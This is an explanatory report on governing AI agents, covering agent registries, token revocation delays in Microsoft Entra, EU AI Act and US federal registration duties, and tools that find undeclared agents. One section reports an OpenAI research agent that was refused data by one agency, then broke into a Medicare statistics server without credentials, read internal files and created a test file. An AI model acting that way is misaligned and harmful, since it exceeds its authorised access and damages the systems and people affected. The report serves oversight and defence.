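In May 2026, six government cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance advises operators to refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry, as TechInformed reported. It also tells them to tie each identity in the registry to authorised roles and periodically reconcile the registry against "the live set of agents".

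The agencies also want developers to give every agent its own keys or certificates. Otherwise, operators would face the shared-token problem from the laptop example. Because the agencies mention keys as well as agents, an operator should refuse a key that nobody recorded, even if an approved agent is using it.

Reconciliation means matching two inventories entry by entry and explaining the differences. Harbour Travel might find an entry with no running agent, which it should retire, or a running agent with no entry, which it should register or shut out. The agencies do not specify how often to do this or where the list of live agents should come from. The source matters because if Harbour Travel takes its live list from the same platform that fills the registry automatically, the two lists will match closely but both will omit the script on a developer's laptop.

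A login service already refuses unknown identities, but it is harder to make sure that every identity it recognises has an owner and purpose on record. A developer with the right permissions can create an ordinary application identity for an agent, and the login service will accept it even if nobody has recorded an owner or purpose.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, even if they keep a good registry. That would rule out a fair number of the agents that companies have already registered.

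### From a token request to a refusal

Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes how Entra decides whether an agent may use a company resource such as a file store. For an agent that acts under its own identity, it works like this:

1. The agent asks Entra for an access token. Each token has one subject, the identity it belongs to, and one audience, the resource it opens. An agent that needs two resources typically needs two tokens.
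2. Entra looks up the agent's identity and applies the company's access policies. These can take account of the agent's blueprint, labels that administrators have attached to it, and whether Microsoft's security tools consider it risky.
3. If no policy blocks the request, Entra issues a token that is valid for a limited time.
4. The agent presents the token to the resource, which checks it and decides what the agent may do.
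5. When the token expires, the agent has to ask for another, and Entra applies the policies again.

For people, the second step can require more evidence, such as a code from a phone. Agents can't supply such a code, so the policies can only allow or block them, as Microsoft Tech Community explains.

Whether an agent with an incomplete record gets access depends on how the administrator writes the policy. One of Microsoft's examples blocks agents labelled as handling confidential data and allows all others, so an agent that handles confidential data gets in if nobody labelled it. Another example admits only agents from a particular blueprint and blocks the rest, which is default deny.

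The labels also have to be in Entra. Harbour Travel might write in its registry that the refund agent is for cancelled bookings only, but the login service cannot act on a sentence in a description box. Someone must turn that sentence into a label or permission that a policy can test.

### Quarantined at minute two

The weakness in the fourth step is that the resource normally cannot tell whether an administrator has changed the record after the token was issued. Entra's tokens carry a digital signature, an expiry time and a list of permissions. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the German security company ERNW, explains that the resource normally checks all of these itself, without contacting Entra.

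Suppose Harbour Travel uses ten-minute tokens, the shortest that Microsoft allows customers to set. The refund agent gets a token for the booking system at minute zero. At minute two an administrator sees strange refunds and quarantines the agent by disabling its identity. Entra will reject its next request for a token, but the agent doesn't need one until minute ten. It can keep issuing refunds for eight more minutes, which is enough time for 240 refunds at one every two seconds.

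The remaining access is simply the token's lifetime minus its age. For an agent quarantined two minutes after it received a token, that gives:

| Arrangement | Access left after quarantine |
| --- | --- |
| Five-minute token, the shortest at the rival login service Okta | 3 minutes |
| Ten-minute token, the shortest at Entra | 8 minutes |
| Entra's default, 60 to 90 minutes | 58 to 88 minutes |
| Entra's longest tokens, 28 hours, if early revocation fails | 27 hours 58 minutes |
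| The resource asks the login service about every call | None after the next call |

Administrators cannot time a quarantine to coincide with a token's expiry. If an agent continuously renews a ten-minute token and they quarantine it at a random time, the token has five minutes left on average. With *n* such tokens for different resources, renewed at unrelated times, the last one expires after an average of 10 × *n*/(*n* + 1) minutes, which is eight minutes for four resources.

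OAuth, the family of standards that Entra's tokens follow, defines a way for a resource to check whether a token is still valid, but Entra doesn't offer it. According to ERNW, Microsoft's reason is that an extra trip to the login service for every call would add too much overhead and would not scale. Microsoft also tried shortening token lifetimes further and found that this made services less reliable.

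The six agencies instead want a central decision on each request, and they describe an invented case to show the risk of relying on old decisions. A company lets a support agent reuse permissions checked at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent and can then call sensitive account functions, because nothing checks the permissions again at the time of the call.

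Microsoft's cost objection is reasonable for a service that handles millions of harmless lookups, but weaker for refunds, deletions and payments, which are rarer and can do more damage. The agencies' narrower recommendation, to demand fresh proof of identity before every privileged call, suits these actions better. Harbour Travel could accept an eight-minute-old token for reading a booking and still check with the login service before money leaves the company.

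### Calling a token back early

Microsoft's alternative is continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies resources of important events, such as an administrator disabling an account. The resource then refuses the token before it expires. This avoids a check on every call, but it works only if the resource is set up to receive these notices and the agent's software requested the right kind of token.

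ERNW tested how many resources support it by requesting tokens for Microsoft's own services and checking each token for a marker showing support. Of the 740 tokens its researchers could read, 33 (about 4.5 per cent) had the marker. The services without support included Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys.

They also timed revocation at four of the supported services by sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused. SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes. These figures are rough because each combination of service and event was measured only three times. ERNW tested user accounts, so the results may differ for agents. Microsoft allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

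Early revocation is more limited for software than for people. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, which covers the identities that applications use, lists Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data, as the only resource that supports it for them. Three events trigger revocation: disabling the identity, deleting it, or a high risk rating from Microsoft's security tools. Developers also have to opt in. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that triggers revocation by flagging an application's identity as compromised, but this too works only if the token contains the marker.

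An attacker can exploit the opt-in by stealing the second, longer-lived credential that software usually holds for renewing its access tokens. ERNW points out that the thief can use it to request an access token without the marker, which no notice will cancel early. Tokens with the marker also have a drawback, since some last up to 28 hours on the assumption that early revocation will work. In ERNW's sample, 7 of the 33 supporting resources issued these longer tokens. Companies can bring the lifetime back down to 60 to 90 minutes by setting a rule on how often users must sign in.

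### Logins the check never reaches

All of this assumes that the agent asks for a token in its own name, but many agents don't. An assistant that sorts an employee's email usually works with that employee's permissions. The employee signs in to the assistant's application, which exchanges the sign-in for a mailbox token whose subject is the employee.

In this case, a policy assigned to the agent will not apply, so Microsoft tells administrators to assign it to users. Blocking an employee's access to email stops a misbehaving assistant, but it also locks the employee out. If the company has registered the assistant's application in Entra, it is better to block users from signing in to that application.

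A home-made script that reuses its owner's saved login has no such application, so Entra applies the rules for employees even if the registry marks the script as forbidden. In November, Microsoft announced controls meant to restrict a risky local agent without affecting the user's own access.

Some agents have full user accounts, with mailboxes and membership in team chats. Microsoft's access policies can currently target these accounts only as a group that includes every agent acting as a user. To stop just one agent, an administrator has to deal with its account directly.

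Old static keys are a simpler but possibly worse problem. Some services accept a fixed string of characters, called an API key, in place of a token. An agent that uses one never contacts Entra, so Entra's policies do not apply. In the example, Harbour Travel disables the refund agent's identity, and ten minutes later the agent can no longer read bookings. But it still has the card processor's key and could keep sending money without being able to check who had cancelled. To stop that, someone must know that the key exists and cancel it at the card processor.

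The six agencies recommend replacing such keys with credentials that expire when the job is done. Until a company has done that, its registry needs to list every key an agent holds and where to cancel it. An entry that notes only that the agent "uses the payment service" doesn't give enough detail to someone who has to cancel a key urgently.

Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Foundry created some agents as ordinary applications, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. These agents may have a tag that marks them as agents, but they have no agent identity. A policy that blocks all agent identities would miss them, and an administrator would have to apply the rules for applications instead.

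Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities might push teams to build agents with generic application identities, which are harder to tell apart from other software. Default deny therefore encourages people to register agents only if registration is easier than the alternatives. If approval takes three weeks and an application identity takes ten minutes, a developer with a deadline will probably choose the application identity. A company can tighten the rules for applications too, or speed up approval, and faster approval is likely to cause fewer arguments.

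### Deleting the entry

Deleting a misbehaving agent's identity may not end its access immediately. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a test in which the author deleted the identity of Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool for trying out requests, after it had received a token. The token kept working for up to 24 hours from the time Entra issued it, although according to Microsoft's documentation the deletion should have triggered early revocation. This was one person's test of one application, and the author suspected that licensing might be to blame, but it shows why an administrator should test whether the old token still works before declaring an incident over.

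That test deleted the identity itself. Deleting an agent's row from a registry that no control point checks has even less effect. The agent's credentials stay in place, and the company loses its record of who owned the agent and what it could access.

Disabling the identity is usually the better first step. Entra then stops issuing tokens to the agent but keeps its record, which investigators will need. The administrator still has to cancel any static keys and either revoke the live tokens or wait for them to expire.

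A vendor can require agents to be registered before they can run. In *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), Microsoft told customers on 1 May that it would retire an older registration interface on 15 June, and that agents not registered again by then would stop working. Google also connects its registry to enforcement. The registry generates the identifiers that access policies refer to, according to Google Cloud, and Agent Gateway can use the same records to control agents. Linking registration to enforcement makes a registry more useful for security, but a clerical mistake can then stop a working agent.

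### Owners who have left

There is little public evidence on how many registry entries are out of date, and most of it comes from companies that sell registries. The most detailed account is Microsoft's, which describes how the company manages its agents with its own product, Agent 365. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Microsoft runs hundreds of thousands of agents and that its administrators use Agent 365 to find agents that are ownerless, unused or duplicates. The report does not give the number of agents in any of these groups, so their share of the inventory is unclear.

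Microsoft still has to validate its own inventory, even though few companies could have better conditions for automatic registration, since it makes the tools for building agents, the registry and the login service. Other companies, with agents spread across several vendors' platforms, should expect more discrepancies. Garima Tiwari, a product manager for Agent 365, said the technology had turned out to be less difficult than getting the IT, security, identity and business teams to look at the same information every week and act on it.

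Entries can also become outdated even when the agent hasn't changed. Microsoft's governance guide reports that its agents tend to drop out of compliance when the company introduces new policies, metrics or deadlines. A change of registry can have a similar effect. AWS required preview customers to move their existing records to a new system at launch, and supplied tools to do so. A team that had stopped paying attention to its agents would probably miss such a notice.

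Agents most predictably lose their owners when people leave, and Microsoft handles this in two ways. If an agent belongs to an individual employee, Microsoft deletes it when that person leaves. If it belongs to a team, someone must periodically confirm that the team still takes responsibility for it. Microsoft lets employees share some personal agents with up to ten people, so a deletion can surprise colleagues who still use the agent.

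Microsoft says Entra now has workflows that notify managers and automatically transfer an agent's sponsorship when its sponsor leaves or changes jobs. This keeps the owner field filled, but it does not ensure that the new sponsor knows what the agent does. A manager who inherits many agents at once may not read about any of them. An organisation could test whether an agent really has an owner by asking the new sponsor to confirm its purpose and permissions, and disabling the agent if the sponsor does not answer within a month.

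Unused agents are hard to identify from sign-in logs alone. Entra's logs mark which requests came from agent identities, so an administrator can look for registry entries with no recent sign-ins. But an agent that prepares the annual accounts may not sign in for eleven months, and deleting it would cause a problem at year end. An agent that works entirely through an API key never appears in those logs, so deleting its entry would leave a working agent with no record. The administrator has to ask the owner before deciding, so a wrong name in the owner field does more harm than most other errors in the registry.

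## Records that operators must file with public authorities

If Harbour Travel leaves an agent out of its internal registry, it breaks only its own rules. Leaving something out of a record that a company must file with a public authority can be an offence. But a regulator usually sees only what Harbour Travel filed, while the company can search its own systems for agents it forgot.

The European Union's database of AI systems and the US government's inventories of its own AI use both depend on records that operators must file. Both should include some agents, though neither is limited to them.

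### Who registers in the EU database

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others appear in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. The registration duty in Article 49 covers the Annex III systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out who must file what:

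| Who files | When | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Before selling it or putting it into use | Contact details, trade name, purpose, the data it uses and how it works, status, countries, any certificate, declaration of conformity |
| Provider that considers its Annex III system not to be high-risk | Before selling it or putting it into use | Contact details, trade name, purpose, the exemption it relies on, status |
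| Public authority that uses a high-risk system | Before using it | Contact details, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of its fundamental-rights and data-protection assessments |

A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. Under Article 71, providers and public authorities enter the data themselves. The European Commission runs the database, and anyone can read most of it. Entries on policing, migration and border control contain fewer details and go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

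The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, but the Act doesn't require anyone to register a system just because it is an agent. Whether an agent belongs in the database depends on what it is for. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes showing which technologies a certification body is competent to assess.

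Harbour Travel's refund agent therefore needs no entry, because refunding bookings is not an Annex III use. If the company builds a second agent to screen job applicants, it becomes the provider of a hiring system and has to register it. If it buys the screening agent instead, the vendor registers and Harbour Travel, as a private company, files nothing. A vendor with 500 customers makes one entry, so the database counts roughly by product, and an authority can't learn from it how many copies are running or which companies run them. The coding assistants on the hundred laptops would not appear in it.

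Omissions seem most likely with general-purpose agents. Suppose a Harbour Travel manager tells an ordinary office agent to rank CVs. The manager probably doesn't know that, under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can become its provider, with a provider's duties.

### Exempt, but still on the list

A provider can decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed ending the registration requirement for such systems. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, restored the requirement but simplified the information providers must submit, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

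The final text removed two of the nine fields, one listing the countries where the system was available and the other briefly summarizing why the provider thought the exemption applied. Readers can now see which exemption a provider claims, but not why. The provider must still document its assessment, and national authorities can request it, but the registration rules don't give that right to a rejected job applicant who finds the entry.

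Keeping the duty was still the better choice. Without it, an authority could not tell a provider that had considered the rules and claimed an exemption from one that had ignored them, because neither would have an entry. Dropping it would also have saved providers little work, since the remaining seven fields are mostly names, addresses and a description of the product.

### When the duty starts

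The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's amendments postponed three sections of the high-risk chapter to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 49 is in a later section of the chapter, not one of those three.

Taken literally, the law has required providers to register high-risk systems since August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Regulators probably couldn't fine anyone before then, so December 2027 is the more realistic start date. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission had only draft guidelines on classification when the amendments came out in July.

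A provider that lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling identical units without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay out of the database for years. However, developers often replace the model inside an agent, and regulators will have to decide whether that counts as a significant change. If it does, few agents will stay exempt for long.

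### Fines, and what inspectors can open

A provider that fails to register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A large firm with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million, and a small one with a turnover of €10 million could owe up to €300,000.

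The Act also comes close to a default-deny rule for public bodies, because Article 26 bars them from using a high-risk system that they find is missing from the database. This may give vendors who sell to governments a stronger reason to register than a fine would, since they could lose a contract over a missing entry.

A regulator would probably have to treat a false entry as a failure to register properly. The Act sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover for misleading answers to an authority's request, but a company registers without being asked. The standard list of fines also omits the duty to register exempted systems, so the penalty for not registering them depends largely on national law.

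The Commission's AI Office has wider powers. It supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Many of the best-known agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, fit this description. Osborne Clarke's text shows that the AI Office can impose fines for breaches of any applicable provision, including those missing from the standard list. It can also order inspections and charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate.

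National authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can also see its source code if they need it to judge compliance and other checks were insufficient. These powers are strong when the authority already knows about the system. If an authority has good reason to think a provider wrongly exempted its system, it must investigate. It can use the database to choose which exempted systems to check.

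However, an authority can't find an unregistered system in the database. Articles 49 and 71 don't require anyone to compare the entries with independent evidence, such as sales records or the software that employers actually run. An authority is more likely to learn of a missing system through a complaint, a competitor or an accident.

### 3,611 use cases

In the United States, federal agencies report their use of AI to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to compile an inventory every year. They report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form and other uses individually. They must also disclose waivers, which excuse particular uses from the government's rules on managing AI risks.

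OMB published the latest inventory on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, more than twice the 1,757 reported for 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only 1,818 of the entries, about half, describe AI that agencies had deployed or were piloting, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

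The number of agents is harder to extract. A use case is a purpose for which an agency uses AI, such as summarising public comments. One use case might involve no agents or a hundred, and one agent might serve several use cases. Global Government Forum lists the main uses as text identification, data analysis, summarisation, prediction and chatbots, and an agent could be doing any of them. A commercial coding agent that thousands of officials use could presumably be covered by a single consolidated line. To count agents, OMB would have to decide what counts as one agent and ask agencies how many each use case involves.

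The growth in the total is also hard to interpret, because agencies may be using more AI or reporting more of what they already used. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which also drew on jobs data and interviews, concludes that adoption has sped up but remains concentrated in a few large agencies. This suggests that some of the growth is real, but it doesn't show how many uses are still unreported.

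### What the auditors found in 2023

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the inventories of 23 civilian agencies in December 2023. GAO analysed the reported use cases and supporting data, compared them with the federal requirements and interviewed officials.

Twenty US agencies reported a total of 1,241 AI use cases. Five gave comprehensive information about each of their use cases, and the other fifteen submitted inventories with gaps or errors. Thirteen agencies left out required details such as the responsible office or a contact person, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*.

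GAO's full report breaks the entries down by stage. Of the uses, 516 were planned and 228 were in production. The stage was unknown for 346, or 28 per cent, and the remaining 151 had labels that the official guidance did not include, such as "exploratory". For two entries in five, it was therefore unclear whether the federal AI system was running in 2022.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and told 15 of them to bring their inventories up to standard. OMB issued new rules in April 2025, and the inventory has nearly tripled since GAO's review, so the old error rate may not apply to the current list. In a 2025 report, GAO used the inventories of 11 agencies to describe how the government uses generative AI, but did not audit their accuracy again. According to that report, the Department of Defense is exempt from the inventory requirement, so the published total leaves out what may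 be one of the government's largest users of AI.

The 2023 audit was better suited to finding faults in entries, such as blank contact fields, than to finding missing entries, because auditors who start from an agency's own data will probably miss a use case that nobody reported. GAO has a legal right to see agency records, so it could compare an inventory with software purchases or login records. That would come closer to what the six cyber agencies recommend for internal registries, which is to reconcile them with live agents.

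OMB's inventory rules set no fine for an agency that omits a use case. OMB can press the agency to file again, GAO can make recommendations that the agency is free to reject, and Congress can summon its officials or cut its budget. An official who knowingly falsified an entry might break the general federal law against false statements, but most gaps probably come from officials who didn't know what their colleagues were running. A fine would achieve little, because it would only move money from one part of the government to another. Public embarrassment may work better, but only if someone outside the agency can find the omission.

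### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia in June 2026 shows how much outsiders can depend on an operator to notify them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending as part of a test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

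Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts tabled in parliament. The times between the main events were:

| Period | Days | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach, which it found in a review of billions of past runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew, and had not told the Australian government |
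| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The notice made its way from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office |

OpenAI told the government that it spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister during those weeks and did not mention the breach.

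The notice finally arrived at 2.42 am, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it almost 36 hours later. Some of the delay was therefore the government's fault, but a direct call to a senior official would have avoided most of it.

The delay also left the portal exposed. Services Australia was working on the weakness by 14 September, 87 days after the agent found it, and until then anyone else who found the same route could presumably have used it. Because the government had missed the intrusion, it started with only OpenAI's account of what had happened. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. It offered supporting evidence and may well be right, but Services Australia had to begin its own investigation almost three months after the event. Government staff also worried that OpenAI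 might announce the breach before they were ready, according to Information Age.

A register like the EU's would not have helped much. The AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions, and it is debatable whether an internal test on live websites counts as real-world testing. Even with a perfect entry, Australia would have known only that the agent existed, not what it had done that morning.

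A duty to report incidents is more relevant. The Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report most serious incidents after becoming aware of them. If a similar rule had applied here, the notice would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it came. But a serious incident under the Act must involve something like a death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights, so reading health statistics and internal file names probably would not qualify.

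Australian law already prohibits computer intrusions, and a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence. The government also plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. A stricter reporting deadline could shorten the 29 days the operator took to report the breach after noticing it, but not the 54 days before it noticed. During those 54 days, Services Australia could have learned of the breach only by detecting it on its own systems. Mynavi News reports that the taskforce is also investigating why nobody did.

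## Where undeclared agents leave evidence

An unregistered agent still has to run on a machine, call a model and access the data it works on. Each of these can leave traces, but different people hold them, and some exist only while the agent is running.

Suppose an analyst at Harbour Travel writes a 60-line Python script to check supplier contracts. The script runs on a company laptop and sends each contract to one of Anthropic's models. The model's reply determines whether the script next opens another file, runs a command that turns a scanned page into text, or adds a line to a spreadsheet. The analyst pays for the model with a personal card and hasn't told anyone about the script because it seemed too small to mention.

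### Two traces on a laptop

Canale and Soulis ran a similar script on a workstation that also had Claude Code installed. Their detector collected very different amounts of evidence about the two:

| Kind of trace | Claude Code | Home-made Python script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the program | Its own program file in a recognisable folder | Only "python.exe" |
| Activity | Opens command shells | Opens a command shell |
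| Network | Connected to Anthropic's service | Connected to Anthropic's service |
| Installation | Editor extension, software package, launcher | None |
| Configuration | Its own settings and data folders | None |
| History | Recent changes in its project folder | None |

An ordinary software inventory would list Claude Code, but for the contract script it would show only that the laptop has Python, as many other laptops do. The script's two traces, the shell and the connection, disappear when it stops. If the analyst converted scanned pages with a Python library instead of a separate command, the script might never open a shell, and the connection would be its only trace while it ran. If the analyst stores the model key as a system setting, that leaves a more lasting trace. The detector records the setting's name but not the key.

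A program that opens an encrypted connection and runs commands isn't necessarily an agent. Installing a JavaScript package with npm does both, so the detector has to identify the service at the other end of the connection. It checks the domain names that the computer has recently looked up and the address ranges that a few providers, including Anthropic, reserve for their models. It compares these with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It never reads prompts or file contents, so it could report that a Python program was connecting to a model, but not that the program was sending company contracts to it.

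This kind of search needs the cooperation of whoever manages the laptops. A detector with an ordinary user's rights can detect only that user's programs, so Canale and Soulis designed theirs to run with full system rights. Defender's search for local agents requires a particular licence and, on a Windows machine, Microsoft's antivirus as the active antivirus software. It looks only for products on Microsoft's supported list, such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw, so it would miss the contract script.

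Searches from the laptop's main system can also miss agents inside containers, the sealed-off environments in which many developers work. In *How to Discover Shadow AI Agents in Your Enterprise*, kenhuangus describes Claude Code running in a container with access to a company's code on GitHub, and proposes installing a second scanner inside each container as it starts. TraceForce, which sells such a scanner, sponsored the article, but Canale and Soulis also list containers among the places where their own detector cannot find agents.

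### What the network shows

If the laptop is in the office, a web gateway could detect its connection to Anthropic. Gateways usually compare traffic with a catalogue of known services. Canale and Soulis report that one of Microsoft's catalogues lists more than 31,000 applications, and that the product that uses it can't discover any others. An analyst who bought the same model through the reseller OpenRouter would appear to be using OpenRouter, and one who used a small, little-known relay might not appear at all.

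If the model runs on the laptop itself, the script's calls to it create no outside traffic. The gateway might have detected the model's original download, and a search of the laptop could still find the model files.

Even a gateway that recognises traffic to Anthropic usually can't tell which program sent it. If Harbour Travel allows Claude Code, the contract script may go unnoticed because its traffic goes to the same place. Microsoft's Global Secure Access traces traffic to the user, device and program responsible, but to cover local agents, a company must install Microsoft's client on each laptop and let the service decrypt web traffic. The company therefore needs much the same cooperation as it would to search the laptops, and must also be willing to inspect what employees send over the web.

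The service's agent discovery feature, still in preview, labels an agent "shadow" if it isn't registered with Microsoft's Entra. An agent that Harbour Travel had recorded only in Amazon's registry could therefore appear as undeclared. Microsoft's examples of shadow agents also include Ollama, which runs models on a computer and isn't by itself an agent under Canale and Soulis's definition. The service's total could include programs that Harbour Travel's registry wasn't meant to cover.

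### Grants, code and bills

The login service may have no evidence of the contract script, because the script reads copies of the contracts already on the laptop, using the analyst's ordinary access to the disk. That would change if the analyst connected the script directly to the company's online file store. The store would prompt the analyst to approve an access grant, which lets a program use some of an employee's access.

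The login company Okta makes a browser plugin that records these grants as employees approve them. According to Okta's *Shadow AI apps*, each record shows the program that asked for access, the service holding the data, the permissions granted and the accounts involved. The plugin works only in browsers that the employer manages. It labels grants that appear to involve AI, but a home-made program called "contract checker" could easily go unlabeled. A grant also doesn't show whether the program used its access or what it did with the data.

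Agents can also use service accounts, which are logins for software rather than people. Astrix, which sells security for such accounts, monitors them along with keys and tokens to find agents that no platform lists, according to Help Net Security's *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents*. This could expose a script that used a nightly sales report's account to read contracts at noon. To detect it, the administrators of the login service and of each business system would have to share their records and know what the account was for, because an agent and an ordinary program can make identical requests.

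Code repositories hold evidence of how an agent works, even when it isn't running. If the analyst had saved the script in Harbour Travel's GitHub account, anyone with read access could see that it called a model and ran commands, and the change history would normally name its author. But the code doesn't show whether the script is in use, or on how many laptops. The analyst kept the only copy on a laptop, so a search of the company's repositories wouldn't find it.

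Bills and audit logs can help reveal an undeclared agent if the company pays for the model. Amazon and Microsoft resell models through their clouds, so a script that used Harbour Travel's cloud account would add a charge to its bill. With suitable logging switched on, the cloud's audit log could also show which identity called the model and when. The finance team might spot the charge, and a cloud administrator could trace the identity, but they would still have to find the program and find out what it was for. Because the analyst paid personally, the contract script appears in neither record, though an expense claim could reveal the payment. Anthropic presumably has a record of the account but has little reason to show it to the analyst's employer.

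### How a scanner builds its list

In April, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source programs for controlling agents. One part searches for unregistered agents. Its documentation, *Agent Discovery*, describes three read-only scanners.

Suppose a developer at Harbour Travel has built an agent for planning trips with CrewAI, a framework that supplies ready-made parts for agents. The toolkit would look for it like this:

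1. The process scanner lists the programs running on the developer's computer and compares the command that started each one with patterns for 11 frameworks and similar tools. A command containing "crewai" would probably match. The scanner removes any keys or tokens in the command before saving it.
2. The configuration scanner searches the folders it has been given for telltale files, such as crewai.yaml for CrewAI or mcp.json for MCP servers. It also checks the files that describe containers.
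3. The GitHub scanner searches the company's repositories for the same kinds of file and for frameworks in the lists of packages that each project needs. It requires a credential that can read the repositories.
4. The toolkit combines identifying details from each find into a fingerprint, a code calculated with a standard function called SHA-256. Finds with the same fingerprint become one entry with several pieces of evidence.

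The fingerprint prevents double counting only if the scanners supply identical details about an agent, because SHA-256 gives a different result if a single character changes. If one scanner identified the trip planner by its folder and another by its repository address, the toolkit would list two agents. If the details were too general, the toolkit would combine separate agents, such as two identified only as "crewai".

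Each piece of evidence also has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a merged entry takes the highest. Three pieces of evidence scored at 0.6 produce an entry at 0.6. If the scores were probabilities and the evidence independent, the chance that at least one piece was right would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. Using the highest score is more cautious, which is sensible because the evidence isn't independent. A developer who writes documentation about CrewAI could trigger all three scanners without running an agent.

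All three scanners would probably miss the contract script. Its command is just "python" followed by a file name, it has no framework configuration file, and it isn't on GitHub. Even if the analyst had used a framework, its name would be inside the script, which the process scanner doesn't read. The toolkit accepts additional scanners, so Harbour Travel could write one that checks for connections to model providers, as Canale and Soulis's detector does.

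What a scanner can find also depends on where it runs. Microsoft's *Tutorial 29 — Agent Discovery* includes a ready-made weekly job that runs on a temporary machine at GitHub and searches for agents in one repository's configuration files. The job doesn't scan laptops, so a company that relied on it could get clean results every week and still have undeclared agents on its laptops.

The toolkit's two guides also differ on the size of the problem. The documentation says that 68 per cent of employees use unsanctioned AI tools, while the tutorial says that 68 per cent of enterprises have agents that their IT departments can't see. Neither gives a source, and the two claims can't both describe the same finding.

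The toolkit can then compare what it found with a registry and give each unregistered agent a risk score.

### Would the evidence exist without a registration?

A product can check an operator's records, rather than just copy them, if it can find agents that nobody has registered on any platform. The contract script would open a connection from the laptop even if it were unregistered, so a product that monitors those connections could find it. A product that only copies the list from Amazon's platform would miss any agent that isn't registered there.

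Many products that promise discovery fail this test. In January, Salesforce (2026) announced automated discovery for "Any AI Agent or Tool" through MuleSoft, its software for connecting business systems. MuleSoft's *Adding a Scanner for Amazon Bedrock* says the scanner copies Amazon's list of the company's agents in a chosen region, much as Microsoft's registry sync does. The scanner leaves out agents that have no address where other programs can call them.

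MuleSoft's *Scanner Prerequisites by Provider* describes similar arrangements for Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and others. To scan Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, the scanner needs permission to read the platform's table of agents.

The accuracy of the copied entries also depends on the platform. According to MuleSoft's *Discovering and Cataloging External Agents with Scanners*, each scan overwrites any corrections the customer has made to the copied details, so lasting corrections have to be made in the original platform. Scans run at most once a day and retrieve up to 1,200 agents each, so a company with 5,000 agents on one platform would apparently need five days to copy them all.

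Express Computer reports that people can still add home-made agents to MuleSoft's registry by registering the agents' web addresses. The contract script has no web address, and its author doesn't plan to register it.

IBM makes a good case against relying on questionnaires and employees' own statements, which soon go out of date. Its alternative is to collect agents' details from "supported agent development and orchestration platforms", where they are probably more current. This can reveal an agent that a team built on an approved platform without telling the IT department. But it only adds another platform to the operator's record, without checking for agents outside that platform.

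Some products mix both kinds of evidence. Okta's *AI agent discovery* lists three sources: sensors on employees' computers, access grants recorded in the browser, and agent-building platforms such as Salesforce Agentforce. The sensors and grants record what a program does or what access it receives, whether or not anyone has registered it, but the platform lists don't. A customer who sees a total of 400 agents would need to know how many came from each source before using that total to check the registry.

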